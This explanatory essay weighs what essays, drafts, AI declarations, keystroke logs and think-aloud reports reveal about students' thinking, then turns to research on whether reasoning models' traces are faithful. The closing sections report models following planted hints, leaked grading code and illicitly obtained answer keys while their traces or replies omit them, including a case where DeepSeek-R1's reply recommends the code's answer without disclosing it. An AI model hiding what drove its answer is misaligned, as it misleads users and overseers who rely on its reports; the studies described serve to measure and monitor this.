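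Wonkhe found that the design of the assessment predicted the gap between what students submit and what they understand better than AI use did, and AI use was not among the strongest predictors. That fits what the students remembered from before AI. One social-science undergraduate described classmates who could not say what their essays meant but had written them to "hit the rubric", the list of criteria that markers use. Benny did much the same with his answer key in the 1970s. But correlations in a single survey can't show how much AI has widened the gap. Wonkhe's view is that a student who wrote a mediocre essay in 2015 probably learned something from the effort, whereas one who has AI structure and write an essay in 2026 may learn nothing.

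In the focus groups, a master's student in finance with an average of 80% said that he used AI as much as possible on modules he disliked, and that his own contribution was to check for errors that might lower the grade. A computing student did an assignment "on autopilot", rated his ability to explain it at four or five, and got a poor mark. Their marks would have misled a teacher only about the finance student. Students generally said they remembered their main argument, were less sure of the reasoning that linked it to the evidence, and almost never remembered why they had phrased things as they did.

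Of the respondents, 91% were confident that essays could show their real learning. Wonkhe explains this by saying that an essay lets students who understand the subject show it, but does not expose those who don't.

### Asking for drafts, notes and declarations

If the finished essay no longer shows how a student arrived at it, teachers may also ask for an outline and drafts, a reflective commentary on how the work developed, a statement of how the student used AI, or the word processor's version history. Some students want this too. A humanities undergraduate in one of Wonkhe's focus groups suggested handing in notes with every essay so that markers could see how much work had gone into it.

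Much of the case for requiring outlines and drafts rests on how people learn to write rather than on preventing cheating. *Behavioral Differences Between Retyping, Drafting, and Editing* (Deane, Roth and colleagues, 2018) summarises the research. Novices tend to write down what they know about a topic in the order they remember it, which researchers call knowledge-telling. Experts change the ideas and their organisation as they write, and may come to understand the subject differently. A novice who has to find ideas, put them into sentences and spell the words all at once can run out of attention for the harder parts. It helps to work on one stage at a time, planning first and editing last. A course that requires an outline in week two and a draft in week five makes students work this way, and a teacher who reads the draft can help with a muddled argument before the essay is finished.

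Teachers can also use process records to decide what kind of help to give. Crossley and colleagues suggest that a long pause may mean a writer has run out of ideas or stopped concentrating, and that constant small revisions may point to trouble with spelling or with forming an idea. Software that detected these signs could offer a hint while the student was still writing, rather than after the essay was finished and marked.

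A good sequence of drafts is better evidence than a single text because its parts have to fit together. The student who asked in her margin why Weimar collapsed ten years after the inflation went on to answer that question in her final version. A design student told Wonkhe about a course that requires a research folder of 100 to 200 pages with analysis on every page, and an English student described an assignment in which she had to develop an argument from one of her earlier blog posts. Before generative AI, few students would have found it worthwhile to fake such a record, because they would have had to invent a great deal of material or pay someone else to do it.

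But nearly everything on the list is more text. A language model that can write an essay can also write an earlier, worse version of it and a thoughtful paragraph about what was wrong with that version. Wonkhe describes the blog assignment as challenging because AI could not produce it from scratch. That may have protected the assignment when students had to supply the earlier post themselves, but a model can write that post too. The length of the design student's folder is also less of an obstacle than it was, because producing 200 pages now takes less work.

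Reflective commentaries are also harder to check than drafts. A marker can compare a draft with the essay, but a commentary describes the student's thinking, which the marker can't observe. Almost any fluent account of early confusion and later insight will fit almost any essay.

A statement of AI use requires students to tell the marker directly whether they used AI, but Wonkhe's focus groups suggest that they may not answer truthfully. A business postgraduate whose tutors gave conflicting advice about AI had to sign a declaration that he had not used it, although he had. "It seems you guys want us to lie to you," he said. A languages student avoided AI partly because she thought declaring it would affect her marks. If admitting AI use carries a risk and denying it doesn't, dishonest users will sign the same form as honest non-users, and markers won't be able to use it to tell them apart.

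Wonkhe goes further, stating in its headline findings that declarations catch "none of the heavy users". The body of the report makes a weaker claim, that heavy users are "presumably" the least likely to declare honestly. That is a reasonable guess, but the study did not compare what students declared with what they had done.

Unlike the other items, a version history is made by software as the student works, and it is harder to alter afterwards. It records when words entered a document and how they changed. The most detailed form is the keystroke log, which records every key press with its time and position. It is also the form researchers have studied most closely.

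### What typing data can show

Deane and colleagues, at Educational Testing Service, had 463 eighth-graders from a school in a poor area of the western United States type a copy of an article, draft an essay, and edit their draft in a later session. When copying, the pupils typed fairly slowly, paused between words as they looked back at the original, and made only small corrections on the spot. When drafting, they typed more fluently but backspaced often and paused longer at the start of words and sentences, where a writer decides what to say next. When editing, they paused for a very long time, jumped to another part of the text, changed something and typed little else.

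The differences are large enough to show that a log contains information about what a writer is doing, but they can also make a log easy to misread. The same pupil, working honestly on the same essay, left quite different traces on different days. A teacher who expected every session to look like drafting might find an editing session suspicious. Deane and colleagues conclude that anyone interpreting a log has to know what the task demanded.

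Crossley and colleagues tested whether a program could use such differences to pick out copied essays. They recruited adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and gave them 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay on a question from an old American college admissions test. They finished collecting these essays before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. From 4,992 essays they chose 500 of the better ones, which averaged 365 words. Other paid workers then copied the 500 essays word for word from the screen.

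In the logs, the writers deleted an average of 115 words and the copyists 17. The writers inserted an average of about 308 characters into text they had already typed, compared with 11 for the copyists. Their average pause lasted 1.6 seconds, about twice as long as the copyists'. The researchers trained several programs on 70% of the logs and tested them on the other 300. The best program classified 99% of the test logs correctly, with three mistakes, and the worst classified 96% correctly.

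Crossley and colleagues expect programs that analyse typing data to outlast detectors that examine the finished prose, because people will keep composing in the same halting way even as AI models become better writers. This is the strongest argument for typing data, and the result is impressive for its intended purpose. It shows that a program can nearly always tell whether an adult composed a short essay in one sitting or copied one verbatim.

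The study doesn't show that the program would be 99% accurate on a university course. The copyists were doing a job and had no reason to hide their copying. Half of the test essays were copied, so the study didn't test whether the program could find a few copied essays among many original ones. Everyone in the study worked in one sitting, whereas students write over weeks, on several devices, and paste in paragraphs from their own notes. The researchers acknowledge most of these limitations and plan to collect other kinds of writing. An earlier experiment they cite, in which 36 people typed short emails and copied a fable, reached only 78% accuracy.

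The researchers write in their discussion that the program labelled two of the original essays as copied, although their table of results shows one such error and two copied essays labelled as original. One of the two writers deleted nothing. Both essays were on topic, well written and free of spelling and grammatical errors. The researchers suggest that the writers might have used an early AI model, or might have thought carefully before typing and got it right first time, but could not find out which. They had instructed people to write their own essays but had not watched them do it, so labelling the 500 logs "authentic" depended partly on trusting the writers.

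### Copying in a real test

Duolingo has tried a similar program on people with a strong reason to cheat, because many universities accept its English test. Candidates take the test at home while software records their screen, camera and typing. The software blocks pasting, so candidates have to type in any answer they got elsewhere. In *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security*, Niu, Shih and colleagues (2025) trained their program on answers to a five-minute writing task from the first seven months of 2024. They had 12,000 answers from candidates whom human reviewers had caught using outside sources, with video evidence, and 126,000 from candidates with a clean record.

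Given one copied answer and one clean answer at random, the program would rate the copied one as more suspicious about 95% of the time, which seems close to Crossley's result. A testing company cannot accuse large numbers of honest people, so Niu and colleagues also set the program to flag only 1% of clean answers. At that setting, it caught 41% of the copied ones.

Duolingo does not publish a rate of copying, but suppose that 20 candidates in a group of 1,000 copy their answers. The program would catch about eight of them and also flag about ten honest candidates, so more than half of the people it flagged would be innocent. Even a program with Crossley's accuracy, which would catch all 20, would flag about ten honest candidates, so one in three of its flags would be false. For this reason Niu and colleagues want a human reviewer to confirm a flag before the company acts on it.

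A flag is still strong evidence of copying, because copied answers are flagged 41 times as often as clean ones. The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence that an answer is clean, because 59% of copied answers also went unflagged. If a teacher thought it equally likely that a student had composed or copied an essay, an unflagged log from a program like this would raise the chance that the student composed it from 50% to about 63%. A teacher who asks for logs as proof of honest work is therefore relying on the weaker evidence.

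The 41% may also be too optimistic. The copied answers came from candidates whom reviewers had already caught, partly with the help of other AI software. That group would leave out candidates who copied without being noticed, and a few of them could have ended up in the clean group. The program may do worse on the cases that reviewers miss.

It also wrongly flagged answers from some regions more often than others, including 2.8% of clean answers from candidates in Eastern Asia and 0.2% of those from candidates in Northern America. A clean answer from Eastern Asia was therefore about twelve times as likely to be flagged, although Niu and colleagues describe the differences between regions as small, which they are in percentage points.

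Duolingo uses typing for another purpose, to find hired helpers who sit the test for many different customers. A program that combined typing with mouse movements recognised 89% of pairs of sessions that came from the same person, at a 1% error rate. The researchers trained it on sessions from honest candidates who took the test twice, because confirmed cases of hired helpers were scarce. Typing data can therefore help to show who was at the keyboard, which would have mattered a good deal in the days of essay mills.

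Typing data can show that a person typed a text, but not that they composed it or that the ideas were theirs. A person can also compose a text without understanding it. Wonkhe's students described essays they had written themselves, citing sources they had chosen for a useful quotation and never read to the end.

### When drafts and essay have the same source

Drafts add to the evidence from an essay only if one can be misleading when the other is not, and often both are misleading together. In the invented class of 200 students, once good essays had become easy to produce, 80 came from students who understood and 70 from students who did not, so the teacher could be only 53% sure that the writer of a good essay understood. Suppose she now asks those 150 students for their drafts, and 72 of the 80 who understood have a convincing set.

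If the other 70 students had help with the essay but have to invent the drafts themselves, perhaps only seven will produce a convincing set. The teacher then has 79 convincing sets, 72 of them from students who understand, so her confidence that each of those 79 students understands rises to 91%. But if whatever produced the essays can also produce drafts, perhaps 63 of the 70 will have a convincing set. Then 72 of the 135 convincing sets come from students who understand, and her confidence is 53%, the same as before she read the drafts.

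Drafts are better evidence of understanding when a student who could get the essay without understanding it would struggle to get the drafts too. Before 2022, getting them was often difficult, because a paid writer would charge for extra versions and a relative who helped might lose patience. Those conditions no longer hold, though the drafts students hand in now could be identical to earlier ones. A teacher who learned to trust drafts before 2022 may therefore still give them the weight they used to deserve.

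Collecting an outline, drafts and a reflection along with the essay does not help establish who did the thinking if one model can write all four. Agreement among them is weak evidence that the student did it, because a single source would produce the same agreement. It could even count slightly against the student, since real drafts tend to contain abandoned ideas and unexplained changes of mind.

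Missing drafts are poor evidence of cheating. Some people plan in their heads and then write with almost no revision, as the two writers whom the program misjudged may have done. Others write on paper or delete old versions. A rule that treats a sparse draft history as suspicious would wrongly implicate these writers, and the easiest way for them to satisfy it would be to fabricate drafts.

Drafts regain value as evidence when the teacher knows where some of them came from. If she saw the student write the first one in class, it no longer depends on the same source as the essay, because she can rely on her own observation.

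### How often students fake process records

There is good evidence that students can get high marks for work that shows nothing about what they know. The University of Reading demonstrated this under blind marking, and the Office for Students heard the same concern across the country. It is also well documented that nearly all students use AI for assessed work, and that many say they submit things they could not fully explain. Duolingo's 12,000 cases show that people under pressure do type out answers they did not compose, but not how common this is, because the company assembled its two groups to train a program and left out many of the sessions that fell between them.

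There is much less evidence about faked process records. A few students in Wonkhe's focus groups said they had signed untrue declarations or felt pushed to do so. None of these studies measures how many students invent drafts, have a model write their reflections or produce a misleading version history. Teachers therefore have no more data to support assuming that most draft histories are false than assuming that most are genuine.

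The two questions about faking also need different research. A university could test whether teachers recognise invented drafts by repeating the Reading experiment with some placed among students' submissions. This would not show how many of the students' own drafts were invented. Surveys could ask students, but they would face the problem Newton found with bought essays, where researchers had to rely on people who had deceived their teachers to be honest with a stranger.

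## Sincere reports that misdescribe the thinking behind them

Suppose a student writes every word of her essay, hands in her real drafts, and adds a commentary in which she tries to explain truthfully how she arrived at her argument. The commentary may still be a rationalisation, so this problem would remain even if nobody cheated. A car buyer does the same thing when he sincerely cites fuel economy for a choice he made for other reasons.

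Psychologists have studied it by finding something that influences people's choices and then asking them why they chose as they did.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment presented as a consumer survey. Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality, and then why they had chosen it.

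People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly whether position might have affected their choice, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer, as if they had misunderstood the question or were talking to a madman. Nisbett and Wilson had found the effect by accident, in a study that tried unsuccessfully to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments. They guessed that people favoured what they saw last because they were used to looking around before buying.

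Nisbett and Wilson explain the mistaken answers by proposing that people asked about their reasons often don't consult any memory of making the choice, but instead consider what would plausibly lead someone to make it. People cite the knit or sheerness of a pair of stockings rather than its position on the table because those are more sensible reasons to prefer it. On this account, people will often be right about their own reasons because the obvious cause is often the real one, but a stranger could be right in the same way.

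Nisbett tested that prediction with a colleague, Bellows. Participants read a long file on a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether she had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants then rated her and said how much each detail had affected their ratings. Their reports closely matched the real effects on their ratings of her intelligence (a correlation of .94), but not on their ratings of how much they liked her (−.31). People who had never seen the file guessed how such details would affect a reader, and their guesses were about as accurate as the participants' reports for both ratings. Critics later objected to the statistics, and their reanalysis found signs that the participants had some access to their own thinking.

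Nisbett and Wilson also pointed out weaknesses in their studies. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they were afraid of looking silly. The researchers had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They did not claim that people could never describe their thinking accurately.

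The stocking experiment also can't show which shoppers were wrong. If position had made no difference, about 13 of the 52 would still have picked the rightmost pair, and they could truthfully have said that position didn't matter. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article, argues that people who conclude from the experiment that introspection is untrustworthy are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to observe. For example, a shopper who says the rightmost pair felt smoother may be correctly reporting how it felt to her, and be wrong only about why it felt that way.

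### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) wrote in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, but that no experimental programme was continuing its work. By then, Johansson and Hall's group had devised a way to catch individual people giving reasons that could not be right.

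Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

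The researchers excluded two people who saw through the trick because the experimenter had fumbled it, which left 354 switches. People noticed only 46 of these, or 13%, at the time. The researchers then interviewed everyone, and even when they counted every switch people said they had noticed, including doubtful cases, the total was no more than 26%. When people didn't notice, they generally explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Some named a feature that only the rejected face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they liked the dark hair. Other explanations fitted the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the face they were now looking at was solemn.

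Independent raters who didn't know which photographs had been switched found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real choices and explanations of switched ones. A reader therefore can't use an explanation's confidence or detail to tell whether its author made the choice it explains.

Johansson and colleagues mention a more radical reading, that people usually invent their reasons and that truthful reports are the exception. The experiment doesn't establish this, because nobody could check the reasons people gave for their real choices. Those reasons may have been mostly true, even though they sounded like the false ones. Choosing between photographs of strangers also matters little to most people. The researchers are sure that most participants would have spotted the switches if told to watch for them.

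The effect also occurs outside the laboratory, and with tastes and smells as well as photographs. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, let shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the samples and asked them to taste or smell their choice again and explain why they had chosen it. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half. People also overestimate their ability to detect a switch. Of those in the photograph experiment who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would notice if somebody switched the faces.

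### Voicing a thought and explaining it

People can be this wrong about a choice they made seconds earlier, but Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue in *Verbal Reports as Data* that asking them how they think can still be useful, depending on what they are asked to say and when.

Short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to at any moment, and people can say these things aloud while they are there. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head may work out that 7 times 45 is 315, and she can say "315" as she goes. But someone adding 3 and 4 remembers that the answer is 7. No intermediate step reaches her short-term memory, so she has no steps to report, and if an interviewer insists on knowing how she did it, she can only guess.

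Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of talking about one's thoughts. At the first, people voice thoughts that are already in words. At the second, they put images or other wordless thoughts into words, which may slow them down. At the third, they have to select, interpret or explain their thoughts, which makes them think about something the task didn't require. Ericsson and Simon predicted that only the third level would change the course of the thinking.

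*How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) gives an example of speech at the first level. A person multiplying 24 by 36 says "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see" and "seven twenty". She has worked out that 6 times 24 is 144 and 30 times 24 is 720, and only has to add them to get 864. A listener who didn't know the problem would struggle to follow her. People who explain themselves to a listener tidy this up, and may switch to a more orderly method because it is easier to describe. Students are especially used to explaining their work, so Ericsson and Simon recommend starting with practice problems to get them out of the habit.

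Good evidence shows that what people say while they work can match what they do. In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people sorted cards and stated the rule they were using each time. Their sorting matched the stated rule on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Like Benny's rule for decimals, these statements predicted behaviour that the researchers could check.

Ericsson and Simon think that most of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence came from questions that people could not answer from memory. Some questions came too long after the event. Others asked people how they would have reacted in different circumstances, or why they had behaved differently from people in another group, which nobody could have been thinking about at the time. Delay can't explain the stocking result, because the interviewer asked as soon as people had chosen. But the effect of position appears only when someone compares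 many shoppers' choices, so it may never have been part of any one shopper's thinking. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are paying attention to and can often report the intermediate results of their thinking. They doubt that people can observe what causes a judgement, but thinking aloud doesn't require people to do so.

### When talking changes the thinking

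Asking people for reasons can alter the process the reasons are supposed to describe. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Ericsson and Simon describe a 1962 experiment in which Gagné and Smith made some players give a reason for every move while practising on smaller stacks. These players later solved a six-disk puzzle faster and in fewer moves than players who had practised without giving reasons. In a follow-up by Wilder and Harvey, players who gave their reasons silently also needed fewer moves, so the improvement came from looking for reasons, not from speaking.

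*Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* summarises Fox, Ericsson and Best's 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies. On average, people performed the same when told only to voice their current thoughts as when they worked in silence. They performed better when asked for something more, such as an explanation of their thoughts. The review adds that merely voicing thoughts may still affect performance on some tasks.

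An unchanged score doesn't prove that the thinking was unchanged, but a few studies looked more directly at how people reached their answers. Newell and Simon compared seven people who thought aloud while looking for logic proofs with 64 who had worked on the same problems silently. Both groups tried much the same steps, including the ones that led nowhere, and found the proofs about as often. Seven people is a small group, but comparing the steps people tried gives better evidence of their thinking than comparing their scores.

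Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment in which students prompted to explain material to themselves remembered and understood more of it than other students. A reflective commentary may therefore be worth setting because it helps students learn. It is still poor evidence of how they wrote the essay, because they have to give reasons, usually write it days or weeks after the thinking, and know that a marker will read it.

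### Think-aloud interviews in test development

Test developers can gather evidence about response processes through think-aloud interviews, in which a test-taker voices her thoughts as she works through the questions and somebody records them. Interviewing people one by one takes time, so Bostic, Sondergeld and colleagues developed a whole-class version, described in *Gathering Response Process Data for a Problem-Solving Measure through Whole-Class Think Alouds* (2021).

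In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023) recorded people thinking aloud as they took a ten-question test of reflection. One question asks what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place. "First" comes to mind quickly, but the correct answer is second. Researchers usually assume that people who get such questions right have stopped to reflect and that people who give the tempting answer have not. The study involved 201 people, about 150 of whom thought aloud. The recordings mostly supported the assumption, but between 19% and 31% of the answers were exceptions, such as correct answers given without any sign of reflection. In the first of the two experiments, people who thought aloud scored about the same as a silent control group.

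In 27% of the recordings from the first experiment, the test-taker mentioned having seen at least one of the questions before, in one case on TikTok. These people did much better than the others. They resembled Messick's musician who already knows the sight-reading piece, and a developer who looked only at their answers would have credited them with reflection.

Interviewers have to allow for steps that people never put into words. If someone in Byrd's study reconsidered an answer too quickly to say so, the raters would have recorded no reflection. Ericsson and Simon quote an earlier psychologist, Karl Duncker, who thought a transcript "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". A step missing from the transcript is therefore weak evidence that the person skipped it. *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research* considers eye movements as another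 source of evidence, but a recording can show that a reader looked back at a sentence without showing whether she was summarising the passage or comparing two parts of it.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Byrd and colleagues note that asking people to explain an answer can suggest that they should justify it rather than recall how they reached it. Ericsson and Simon warn against leading questions. If an interviewer asks, "Did you use a subgoal?", a person can say yes without remembering anything, whereas someone who mentions a particular subgoal unprompted has probably used it. Pressing people for an answer can also produce an inaccurate report. In one experiment, a boy had learned to tell which patterns meant he would win on a wheel of fortune, but said he didn't know how they differed. When the experimenters pressed him, he gave a description that did not match the patterns.

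Delay makes all of this worse, because thoughts leave short-term memory within moments. After a series of similar problems, people may confuse one with another, or solve one again and describe what they did the second time. Interviewers can avoid this by recording what people say as they work. If talking would get in the way, they can choose a short task and ask immediately afterwards what the person remembers thinking.

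### Working, report and justification

The shoppers' praise for the stockings defended a choice they had already made, whereas the woman's muttered "carry the 2" was a by-product of a calculation still in progress. Written reasoning can also be part of the thinking. All three kinds can appear in the space for working on a mathematics exam.

One pupil has to multiply 47 by 36 and can't do it in her head. She writes 47 × 6 = 282, then 47 × 30 = 1,410, and adds the two to get 1,692. These lines count as working because she uses them to reach the answer, so if she misreads her own 282 as 232, she will get 1,642.

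A second pupil multiplies 19 by 6 in his head. He takes one six away from 20 sixes and gets 114. Then he writes 20 × 6 = 120 and 120 − 6 = 114. These lines report his thinking accurately, but the answer didn't depend on them. If he had carelessly written 130 for 120, he would still have known that the answer was 114. His report could also be sincere but false, if he forgot what he did and wrote down the method he normally uses.

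A third pupil knows from her times tables that 12 × 12 is 144. Her teacher wants to see a method, so the pupil writes 12 × 10 = 120, 12 × 2 = 24 and 120 + 24 = 144. These lines correctly justify the answer, but she did none of these sums to find it. She hasn't necessarily deceived anyone, since a proof need not describe how its author found the result. The teacher is mistaken only if she reads the lines as a report of how the pupil got the answer. Anthropic has found its Claude models doing something similar, explaining an addition by the schoolbook method after computing it another way.

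The layout doesn't show which kind of text a pupil has written. The third pupil's lines would be working if a classmate who didn't know his tables wrote them to find the answer. They would be a report if another classmate wrote them just after doing those sums in her head. A text can also be more than one kind. Ericsson and Simon say that many scientists regard writing as the most effective way to develop their thinking, because they can criticise an idea once it is on paper. A scientist may begin a paragraph to justify a conclusion, notice that the argument fails, and change the conclusion, which makes the paragraph part of her working too.

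## Faithfulness: whether a trace names what moved the answer

Much of the evidence on whether traces are faithful comes from experiments in which researchers ask a language model the same question twice with one difference, then check whether the answer changed and whether the trace mentions the reason. Teachers have no close equivalent, because they cannot send a pupil back to the start of an exam and change one thing.

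Faithfulness is how accurately a trace represents what produced the answer, and the idea predates reasoning models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They had other kinds of explanation in mind, such as heat maps that highlight the words a program supposedly relied on. They describe a judge who reads a program's prediction about whether someone will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge will rely on it in a decision with legal consequences. A recent thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still uses the same definition of faithfulness.

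Faithfulness is different from plausibility, readability and correctness. Suppose a bank asks a model whether to lend to an applicant, and the model refuses because of her postcode. If the trace discusses only her income and debts, it is plausible but unfaithful. If it reads "wrong side of the river, refuse", it is faithful, though it would convince nobody that the refusal was sound. A trace in clipped phrases and two languages might also describe the role of the postcode accurately and still baffle the loan officer. A faithful trace can also lead to an incorrect answer. If the model approves another applicant because it added up his debts wrongly, a trace containing the mistaken sum shows how the model reached the wrong decision.

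Monitorability is how well a reader can predict a specific property of a model's behaviour from its trace. If the bank's compliance officer only wants to know whether the model used the postcode, a trace that mentions it will serve her even if it omits how the model weighed everything else. METR, which evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* that most safety analyses may not need a trace to be faithful in every situation. It prefers to think of the trace as a scratchpad the model uses rather than a narrative about its reasoning.

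Nobody can tell whether a trace is faithful just by reading it carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against asking people to rate faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The ratings can therefore only measure plausibility. An explanation can also help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a program's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions by trusting the nicer-looking explanations, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the program worked.

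Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation only approximates the process it explains, so a critic can nearly always find a case where it fails. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. The experiments on traces are mostly narrower and test whether the trace mentions one influence that the researchers introduced.

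### The hint test

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these features changed the models' answers but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

Later researchers have mostly used multiple-choice questions. The experimenter asks the model a question and records its answer, say C. She then asks the same question with a cue that points to another option, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is A." If the model stays with C or moves to B, she discards the case. If it moves to A, she counts it as influenced and checks whether the second trace mentions the professor. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced cases in which the trace mentions the cue.

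The cue may be the user's own opinion, an answer the model supposedly gave earlier, a tag in the question's formatting that contains an answer key, or a few lines of leaked grading code. It may also be a black square that appears beside the right option in a series of worked examples and then beside option A in the real question.

The hint test resembles the stocking experiment but comes closer to identifying individual cases, because the same model answers the same question with and without the cue. But a model may give different answers on two runs even without a cue. A 2026 study on the forum LessWrong measured how often this happens. A human designed the study, and an automated research system developed at Redwood Research carried it out. When asked again about questions they had got wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right about 15% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. If a cue had pointed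 to the right answer, it would have seemed to cause these corrections, and a trace that didn't mention it would have seemed unfaithful even though the cue made no difference. This is much less of a problem with cues that point to wrong answers.

### How often models mention the hint

The best-known figures come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models. Averaged across the different kinds of cue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. When the cue gave the answer after the message "you have gained unauthorized access to the system", the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that omitted the cue were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving it out to save space.

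*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on twelve models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and cues that always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases with a written cue, the model switched to the answer the cue suggested. The share of traces that acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size hardly predicted this share. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but they acknowledged the cue in 56.3% and 81.0% of traces, respectively.

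The kind of cue also mattered, but not consistently. In Young's data, models acknowledged 79.4% of cues that came from unauthorised access to an answer key and 53.9% of those that came from a professor. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found the opposite order, with models acknowledging leaked answers only 1–3% of the time and cues that appealed to their tendency to please 17–47% of the time. The two studies used different models and worded their cues differently, so nobody can yet say in general which influences a model will disclose.

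A more regular pattern is that models disclose harmful hints more readily than helpful ones. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1’s Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers (2025) tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged strong harmful hints in 94.6% of cases but helpful hints in fewer than 2%. The helpful hints still affected the traces, because R1 rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had one.

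Redwood Research's system compared right and wrong hints across thirty models and found that every model mentioned wrong hints more often. The median gap was 34 percentage points, and it was still 19 points after the system removed questions that the model could sometimes answer correctly without help. One possible explanation is that a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working, giving it something to write about, but neither study tested this. If the pattern is general, studies that use only wrong hints, as Young's did, will overstate how often models mention hints that help them.

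Anthropic had written in the documents it publishes with new models that recent versions of Claude hardly used such hints any more, which raised doubt about whether the test still works. But the Redwood Research study found that all ten Claude models it tested, including Claude Fable 5, still followed the hints, although they followed wrong hints less often than the older models had. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them.

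That last result is hard to interpret because only summaries of the traces were available for every GPT and Gemini model and for the newest Claude models. A summary may leave out a hint that the raw trace mentioned, so the rates for these models cannot be compared with those for models whose raw traces are available.

The final answer is an even poorer guide to what influenced it than a summary is. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a program searched the traces and the visible answers separately for words connected with the hint. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed a wrong hint, the program found such words in the trace but not in the answer. In another 11.8% it found them in neither, so a user who reads only the answer will miss the hint's influence in most of these cases.

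The 55.4% figure may overstate what answers leave out. The search terms included "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which a trace of several thousand words could easily contain without referring to the hint. An answer may also omit the hint because the user asked only for the answer, not for how the model reached it.

### What counts as a mention

R1's 39% is one of several published figures for that model. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used a similar test and reported 59%. Young scored the same set of traces by two methods and reported 74.8% by one and 94.8% by the other. Some of the spread between studies comes from differences in the wording of the hints, and R1 itself may have changed between them.

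*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), also by Young, compares three ways of scoring the 10,276 influenced cases. The first searched each trace for set phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second ran the same search, then passed unmatched traces to a panel of three language models, which decided by majority vote. The third gave every trace to a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, and asked whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. The overall faithfulness rates were 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%.

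The disagreement was much larger for some hints. When a professor had supposedly recommended the answer, the panel method counted 97.3% of the traces as faithful and Sonnet counted 53.9%. Young gives an example of the kind of trace that divided them, in which the model writes that the professor suggested B, then that after careful analysis of the chemistry "I also arrive at B". The phrase search counts the trace as faithful because it mentions the professor. Sonnet counts it as unfaithful because the model claims to have worked out the answer for itself.

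The two methods test for different things. A monitor looking for anything that might have swayed the model can use the bare mention of the professor's opinion, because it shows her where to look. But the model had changed its answer to B when that opinion appeared, so the trace probably misrepresents the opinion's role when it claims independent analysis.

The method can also change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve under the panel method and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think rose from ninth to third. Young had no human labels to determine which method was more accurate. Rates from different studies are therefore a weak basis for ranking models, even when the studies all say they measure "faithfulness".

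In one case from the Redwood Research study, R1 had to choose the next step for a mentally competent 87-year-old woman who was refusing insulin. Leaked grading code marked option B, a court order for a guardian, as correct. R1's raw trace contains a long argument for option C, which respects her refusal. The trace mentions the code several times, includes the line "I shouldn't rely on that", later proposes B because of the code, and ends by choosing C. The visible reply then recommends B and justifies it without mentioning the code.

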